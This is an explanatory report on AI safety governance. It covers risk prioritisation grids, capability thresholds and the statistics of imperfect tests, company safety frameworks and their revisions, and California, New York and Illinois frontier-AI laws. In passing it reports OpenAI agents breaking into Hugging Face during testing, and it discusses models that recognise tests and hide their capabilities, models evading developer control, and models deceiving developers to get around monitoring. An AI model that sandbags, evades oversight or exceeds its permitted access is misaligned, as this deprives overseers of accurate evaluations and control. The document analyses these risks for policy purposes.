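The World Internet Conference is more cautious about research that could lead to artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important domains. It notes that nobody has a rigorous scientific guarantee that such systems would remain controllable, so it recommends caution in related research, development, deployment and use until adequate safety and controllability have been established.

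For other severe risks, the safeguards are due before deployment. Including research is significant because a system that got out of control in a laboratory could do harm without ever being deployed. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. However, the recommendation is hard to apply because it sets no standard for what counts as adequate.

The extra caution also makes up for a weakness in the grid. In the chapter on the grid, the World Internet Conference calls for safeguards before deployment only when a situation is both urgent and potentially severe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could judge it less urgent and choose long-term monitoring, the same priority given to lower exam marks. The executive summary drops the urgency condition and calls for testing before deployment wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse.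 The summary's rule is better because a distant danger can still be irreversible.

### Why careful users can disagree

The World Internet Conference describes its judgements as qualitative comparisons and sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension or weights for the factors within each. Two engineers who accept the same facts could therefore disagree about the agent in the power utility. One might consider the case less urgent because the agent has caused no harm yet, while the other might consider it very urgent because operators would have only seconds to correct a bad command.

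Users could also disagree about whether to assess harms one incident at a time or in total. For rapid response, the World Internet Conference considers the effects of an individual incident, so one fraud counts as local, while for long-term monitoring it considers effects that accumulate across society. If users added up a year of fraud the way they add up a generation's lost learning, the consequences would be widespread, and fraud might belong under safeguards before deployment. Companies that make voice-cloning tools would then have to prevent misuse before release, instead of leaving most of the work to banks.

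Users could reduce such disagreements by agreeing on rough cut-offs in advance, for example losses above $1 billion a year or harm expected within two years. Two teams could also place each case separately and, if their answers differed, use the cut-offs to help find which judgement they disagreed on.

### What happens when probability is left out

The grid has no separate place for the probability of harm, which becomes a problem when a government has to divide a budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that voice-cloning fraud costs $10 billion every year and that an AI-related catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The catastrophe's expected annual cost would be higher than the fraud's only if its probability were above 0.2% a year.

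| Risk | Chance in a given year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Certain | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Catastrophe, lower estimate | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Catastrophe, higher estimate | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion |

Fraud ranks above the catastrophe if the catastrophe's probability is 0.1%, and below it if the probability is 1%. The order changes at 0.2%, where both have an expected loss of $10 billion. Experts' estimates of extreme risks often differ by more than this factor of ten, so a government that ranks risks by expected loss has to decide whose estimate to believe. On the grid, the catastrophe could receive the same priority whether its probability is 1%, 0.1% or one in a billion.

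Leaving probability out has advantages. A sceptic and a worried expert can agree that developers should test for a dangerous capability even if they disagree about how likely an attack is. The four priorities also involve different kinds of work, so a government can often pursue all of them. For example, specialists who test models for dangerous biological knowledge could not usefully swap jobs with staff in a bank's fraud department.

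But the two groups may still compete for the same money, and the grid offers no way to divide it. Users also need some idea of probability to apply the grid. They can't judge how much time remains to intervene without guessing when the harm might happen, and they have to leave out countless disasters that seem too far-fetched. Colleagues can ask an official where an estimate of "1%" came from, but it is harder to question a rating of "high urgency" when nobody has stated the guess behind it.

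To set a budget, governments need to know what their spending would achieve as well as how likely each harm is. Suppose that $1 billion spent on fraud prevention would prevent a fifth of the losses, or $2 billion, and that the same sum spent on testing models and preparing for epidemics would halve the chance of the catastrophe. Even at the lower estimate of 0.1%, this would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion. Testing and preparation would then be the better use of the money, although the expected loss from the catastrophe is only half that from fraud.

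Experts in the MIT-led survey estimated probabilities, and their results differ from the World Internet Conference's priorities. The experts expected the most severe harms by 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The World Internet Conference considers crime and misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns.

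Concentration of power would probably fall under long-term monitoring on the grid, because it builds up gradually. But the experts gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if companies and governments took cost-effective steps against it. One expert called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits and so gain more power. If so, a few years of monitoring could use up much of the time available to intervene.

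### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Public attention is limited, as well as money, and some critics think extinction risk takes too much of it. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses such risks, notes that *The Washington Post* published a similar piece a week later, quoting critics who complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. Some critics add that the focus on speculative future systems suits technology companies because it draws scrutiny away from harms their products already cause.

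*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested part of this charge with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the responses.

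Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. People who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June.

Reading about existential risks did not consistently lower participants' concern about immediate harms. In the May experiment, those who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger June experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even after reading about existential risks, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

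This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias, misinformation or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so the stories about extinction did not replace any others, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction may take the space of one about biased software.

The experiments also cannot show how politicians and officials divide their resources. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a legislature has to divide its limited hearing time between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in the May experiment, but their article focuses on perceived capability, likelihood and impact. Even strong public support for policies would not show which bills legislators had dropped or which research had lost funding.

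To test whether debate about extinction diverts attention and money from present harms, researchers would have to follow hearings, grants and regulators' staffing over several years and estimate what governments would have done without that debate. An increase in spending on both kinds of risk would not disprove diversion, because present harms might otherwise have received even more.

Some people have read too much into the experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

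Warnings about extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than critics of those warnings fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want stricter rules for advanced AI have a practical reason to discuss present harms too.

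### The risk of waiting for harm to appear

The opposite complaint is that governments that start with observable harms may address the gravest risks too late. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term.

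A low near-term probability of harm is a good reason not to spend much on an emergency response now, but a weaker reason to delay preparation. Suppose a government needs five years to recruit specialists, develop reliable tests of whether people can control an AI system, and pass laws that use those tests. If it waits for the first clear warning, and that warning comes two years before a dangerous system, it will finish preparing three years after the system arrives.

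Users of the grid can allow for this by subtracting preparation time from the time they think remains. If preparation takes five years, someone who expects dangerous systems in twenty years would have fifteen years to spare, while someone who expects them in five would have none. They would still disagree about the date, but both would have to explain why it was safe to wait.

Like the argument for precaution, this one could justify preparing for almost any remote danger. Very early preparations may also not suit the technology that eventually arrives. An advantage of working on present harms is that people can check the results. A bank can find out within months whether a new security check has reduced fraud, and replace it if it hasn't. A government that prepares for a catastrophe may never learn whether its preparations worked or the danger was always small.

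A government could reserve a fixed share of its AI safety budget for severe risks that have not yet caused harm, and divide the rest according to the harm people are suffering now. It could then respond to a sudden wave of fraud without using up the money for testing dangerous models, or to an alarming forecast without emptying the fraud team's budget. Ministers would still have to decide the size of the reserved share, which depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

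## Thresholds that trigger safeguards before harm occurs

Governments have to decide when to restrict a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Many frameworks use an if-then rule. If a model proves able to do a particular dangerous thing, its developer must have particular safeguards in place before going further. A sceptic and a worried expert could both accept this kind of rule.

### How an if-then rule works

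METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies that use capability thresholds, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. To write such a rule, a developer works backwards from a harm to a test. For an epidemic started by someone with only basic technical training, the steps would be:

1. Name the harm. A person releases a pathogen that kills thousands.
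2. Find the capability that the harm depends on. This attacker cannot make the pathogen without an expert, so the question is whether the model could take the expert's place.
3. Test for that capability. Developers can begin with cheap sets of questions and then watch beginners attempt the practical work, as Hong and colleagues did.
4. Attach safeguards to the result. If the model gives substantial help, the developer has to filter requests about pathogens and protect the model's weights from theft.

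Protecting the weights matters because someone who steals them can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, because a thief or the model itself could cause harm before any customer has access.

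Stelling and colleagues expect developers to pair a key risk indicator, which measures the danger a model poses, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. A developer might decide that if a model doubles beginners' success rate in the laboratory, its filters must stop 99% of skilled attempts to get around them. If the filters stop only 90%, the developer pauses until they improve. Without the control indicator, a developer could satisfy the rule with any filter, even an ineffective one.

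When those measures are insufficient, a developer needs positive evidence that the system is safe. The developer can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would hold even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Inability is the simplest to test, but it becomes harder to claim as models improve. For loss of control, the developer would then have to rely on safeguards that the model might try to evade, or on evidence about how the model is inclined to behave.

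Aviation and nuclear power developed much of their safety practice by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some harms may be irreversible and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. A company that sets its threshold before training also has less reason to choose a convenient one, because it has no finished product waiting for release.

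### What sets off the rule

A useful trigger is something that people can measure before any harm occurs. Frameworks use four main kinds.

| Trigger | Example | When people can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in EU law, 10^26 in California's | Before training ends | Only a rough guide to what the model can do |
| Developer's size | More than $500 million in annual revenue in SB 53 | Every year | Misses small developers of dangerous models |
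| Measured capability | OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | Once there is a model to test | Tests can miss a capability |
| Estimated risk | A maximum yearly chance of a given harm | After tests and a study of likely attackers | Depends on guesses |

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier above 10^26. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, which makes compute convenient for deciding who needs to prepare.

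A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Developers could then reach it while staying far below California's threshold.

Revenue thresholds exempt start-ups and universities from rules written for large companies, but a young company can train a dangerous model before it earns much. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law tries to address this by also counting research spending. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory even if it had no products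 to sell.

In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on general measures of a developer's size. They considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but wanted policymakers to combine it with others for most purposes. They thought risk evaluations and a model's observed impact were promising triggers but still had practical problems to solve. They also wanted governments to be able to update thresholds.

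SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines compute with revenue and has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to its definitions each year from 2027, but a model's abilities do not determine whether the law applies. Compute and revenue are workable criteria for deciding which developers have to run tests, but not for deciding which safeguards a particular model needs, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how much information about pathogens they can provide.

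Proposals also set different thresholds for harm. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would exceed the bill's damage threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

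Developers that sign the EU code sort each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do. They can also use other measures, such as risk estimates, to define the tiers. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached. Developers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy that developers can adapt, defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. This definition is nearly circular. The policy makes it more specific by referring to test results, threat modelling, and the scale and probability of harm, but developers would still have to judge how much risk is too much. Two companies could therefore put equally dangerous models in different tiers.

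### A hazard scale set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short US proposal that names no author or issuing organisation, would give this judgement to the federal government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers similar areas, namely chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

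The main benefit would be a common standard. A company could no longer gain an advantage by describing a dangerous model as moderately risky, and a hospital or bank could compare products from different developers. The idea has a precedent in the industry, since Anthropic loosely modelled its 2023 AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels laboratories use for pathogens.

The proposal is modeled partly on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Those categories depend partly on how much radioactive material a building holds, which an inspector can measure, and physicists know what that material can do. AI has no comparable quantity. Biosafety levels are a closer match because experts have to judge how easily a pathogen spreads and how ill it makes people. But an AI system, unlike a pathogen, may behave better when it is being tested.

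Agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for applying them. That is very little time to agree on what counts as loss of control, and the proposal doesn't specify how many levels there would be or what each would require. It calls for checking the levels against real incidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face would be a useful first case. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, so a scale that applied only at release would have applied too late. The proposal would cover the period before release by placing federal examiners inside companies while developers are still building the models.

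### What a clean test result leaves unknown

Any rule that depends on a model's capabilities also depends on the accuracy of the tests for them. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that a test detects the capability 80% of the time but also gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the harmless ones, so about 2.4% of the 830 cleared models would be dangerous.

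Now suppose that some models recognise the test and hide what they can do, so the catch rate falls to 40%.

| Catch rate | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% | 31% |

The chance of danger after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)], where *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The value of *p* has a large effect. If it were 50%, a clean result would leave an 18% chance of danger with the better test and 40% with the worse one.

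A clean result from either test therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous below the initial 10%. But the chance that at least one dangerous model has passed rises as more models pass. If ten models passed and the errors were independent, that chance would be about 22% with the better test and 51% with the worse one. Developers also cannot directly tell when the catch rate has fallen, because a model that successfully hides its abilities gets the same result as a model that lacks them.

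A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Such a test, with the same accuracy, would reduce the remaining 2.4% to about 0.5%, but it would add almost nothing if the model recognised both tests. A developer would therefore gain more from combining different methods, such as examining a model's internal workings and watching how people use it after release, than from adding more questions of the same kind.

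A developer can also set the threshold lower as a safety margin. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 95% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. A model that passes the test would then have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, but the test would also flag 270 of the 900 harmless models, and each would need safeguards or further study. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what follows an alarm, because extra monitoring for a harmless model is a nuisance, while a six-month delay could be very expensive.

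Several developers added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without proof that their models were dangerous. Under this approach, a developer has to show that danger is unlikely before leaving safeguards out. If a rule required safeguards unless the remaining chance of danger was below 1%, neither of the clean results in the table would be enough to release a model without safeguards.

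In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies leave such errors out of their policies. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation long concerned with extinction risk, but the views are only those of its three authors. They reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. They concluded that none of the five allowed adequately for tests that miss a dangerous capability or stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards.

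Collman and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the companies' wording. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote of models that "pose" risks of severe harm, but they think it should refer to models that it assesses to pose such risks. The difference matters because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Customers may later find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further, so a model that passed at release can become dangerous without any change by its developer.

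Acting before harm occurs has been compared to crossing a minefield. A person has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting others, and allow for those they still can't detect. Most frameworks are best at avoiding known dangers and worst at allowing for unknown ones. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. It also said there that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments, so such a case is hard to believe.

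Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, as NASA often does. Suppose a model still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous after the test. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that someone tries to use it for a mass-casualty attack, and a 10% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards and succeeds. The yearly risk is 0.024 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.012%. If the company accepts at most 0.02%, it can release the model. If the chance that the model is dangerous is instead 6.9%, the yearly risk is about 0.035% and the company has to stop.

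Nobody knows whether the 5% figure is right. If the true figure were 10%, the model with the better test result would also exceed the limit, and a company eager to release it could choose the lower number. Collman and colleagues expect outsiders to dispute the numbers and see this as part of the reason to publish them. They are right that critics can argue with a published 5% more easily than with a statement that risk is acceptable. They also think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, which many researchers reject, but their criticism of the tests does not depend on that view.

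Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identified six measurement problems in putting these frameworks into practice. Few companies had published a framework at the time, and most have since revised their policies, so the paper is now more useful as history than as a description of current tests. The basic difficulty is still that a company can measure a model's answers precisely without knowing how much they would help an attacker.

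### Scores for the companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. The complaint that nuclear-style standards are unrealistic for a young industry doesn't apply to this comparison, because it uses only practices already in the companies' frameworks.

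The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, while combining the best practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe important steps, including pausing development, so an outsider could not tell what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

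All the companies found risk analysis harder. Even their best practices combined would have scored only 39%, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Safeguards against loss of control were especially undeveloped, as companies typically described research they hoped to do without specifying what safeguards a threshold would trigger. Revisions had also weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

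The exact scores deserve some caution because the criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also worked on the scoring. A company with a sound but different approach could therefore do badly. The researchers also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader approach and uses an independent review panel, so it usefully complements a study of policy documents.

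*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines a single framework in more depth. It uses a method first developed to explain how objects influence what people do. The method distinguishes between allowing, encouraging, discouraging, requesting, demanding and refusing an action. Only demands and refusals leave no way around them. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a concrete barrier refuses entry.

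One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests testing but does not require it, and prioritizes testing in only three of the 24 risk categories in an MIT repository. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without its participation. A board committee oversees those decisions.

Coggins and colleagues find that the framework demands nothing, and they stress that it is materially just a PDF file. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the same is true of any policy that a company writes for itself, and every voluntary framework would probably fail this part of the analysis. Their finding about the chief executive is more specific and more serious. OpenAI could address it by, for instance, requiring the board committee's consent before releasing a model against its advisers'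 recommendation.

Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. It argues that OpenAI's removal of the "Medium" level from the framework encourages the release of models with dangerous capabilities at that level. OpenAI said the level had played no operational part in its safety work, and it had already released o1 with a Medium rating for biological and chemical risks. Removing the level allows such releases but does not encourage them. The paper also states that the chief executive co-leads the board committee, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, and the members it named did not include him.

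### When competitors do not stop

A company loses the most by respecting a threshold when a rival is about to release a similar model. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could fall across the industry.

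Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of a company weakening a threshold commitment. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By March 2025, it still promised to pause if it could not meet the required safeguards, but Collman and colleagues noticed that it had removed the promise to plan for a pause.

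Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals.

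Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

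The argument about competitors has some force. If a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six months, the rival reaches the same capability after three. The pause then delays the danger by only three months, and the rival leads for the rest of it. With a one-year lead, the same pause would delay the danger by the full six months. It is therefore coherent for a single company to pause only when it has a lead.

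A rule that requires a company to pause only if it has a significant lead works badly if every company adopts it. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. The safeguard then disappears when developers are under the most pressure to hurry. The uncertainty of the tests is a weaker reason for relaxing the rule, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could instead act as if it is, as Anthropic itself had done with Claude Opus 4.

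Competition is also the best argument for putting thresholds into law, since a developer loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups signed a letter to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government set binding safety standards. They argued that companies could not be trusted to write the rules that protect the public.

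Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved in the same direction on 30 November, when he proposed mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can evidently still slow down by choice, but outsiders could not have predicted this delay from a published threshold.

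Some safety experts told Common Dreams that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A US law could make American developers stop at the same threshold, but if a foreign competitor were close behind, Congress would face pressure to relax it for the reason Anthropic gave when it relaxed its own.

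## Disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks

A capability threshold does little for the public unless someone outside the company can find out that a model has crossed it. Under nearly every framework, developers should therefore publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, give outsiders access for tests or audits, and let employees raise concerns without losing their jobs.

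Disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks can reduce present harms and produce evidence about later ones. If a developer reports that its agent broke into a company's network, other companies can fix the same weakness within days, and researchers can add the case to the evidence on whether people are losing control of such systems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents California's SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours disclosure and incident reports over technical mandates and approval before release.

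### What developers must disclose under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, places duties on two groups. Frontier developers are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers also have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. The law's text is available in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

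Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
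- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage risks from models used inside the company. METR found that company policies commonly set conditions for halting development or deployment. A large developer that publishes such a condition and then ignores it now breaks the law. But it can weaken the condition if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

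Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

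Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

### Incident reports and near misses

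A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
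2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth heading covers near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If thieves stole the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

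The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. SB 53 does not require anyone to notify the victim of an incident or other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

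### Employees and outside testers

An employee may know about a problem that the company's published documents omit. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them.

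An employee who sues must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. They don't share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

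These protections do not cover an engineer with no safety role, who has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. They also do not cover disclosures to journalists. New York's final law has no whistleblower section. Illinois does protect employees, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that state's internal reporting duties as stronger than those in the other two states.

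Outside testers have less support than employees. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours that would legally protect researchers who evaluate models independently. Without a safe harbour, a researcher who tries to break a safeguard may violate the developer's terms of use and lose access to the model. SB 53 contains no safe harbour and gives nobody a right to test a model. A developer could apparently comply with the disclosure rule by stating that no outside evaluator took part.

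### Audits in Illinois, but not in New York

Testers examine a model, for example by trying to get it to plan an attack, while auditors examine the company, such as by checking whether it ran the tests it had promised. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits, but only Illinois has enacted the requirement.

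Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when SB 315 became law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied mainly on documents written by developers.

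The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, with audits beginning in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. It can see unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

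The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, so officials may see less than the auditor did.

This audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework. It covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reports come under a different section, but the auditor would still check whether the developer had followed its own published procedure for responding to incidents.

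New York's law has changed more than once. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version required developers to conduct annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires no annual audit or safety review, and it caps penalties for breaking the main duties at $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

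New York gives its regulator more power to add rules. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office can consider extra reporting and publication duties, such as providing more information after an incident. Large developers must register with it, renew their registration every two years and share the scheme's running costs.

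| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

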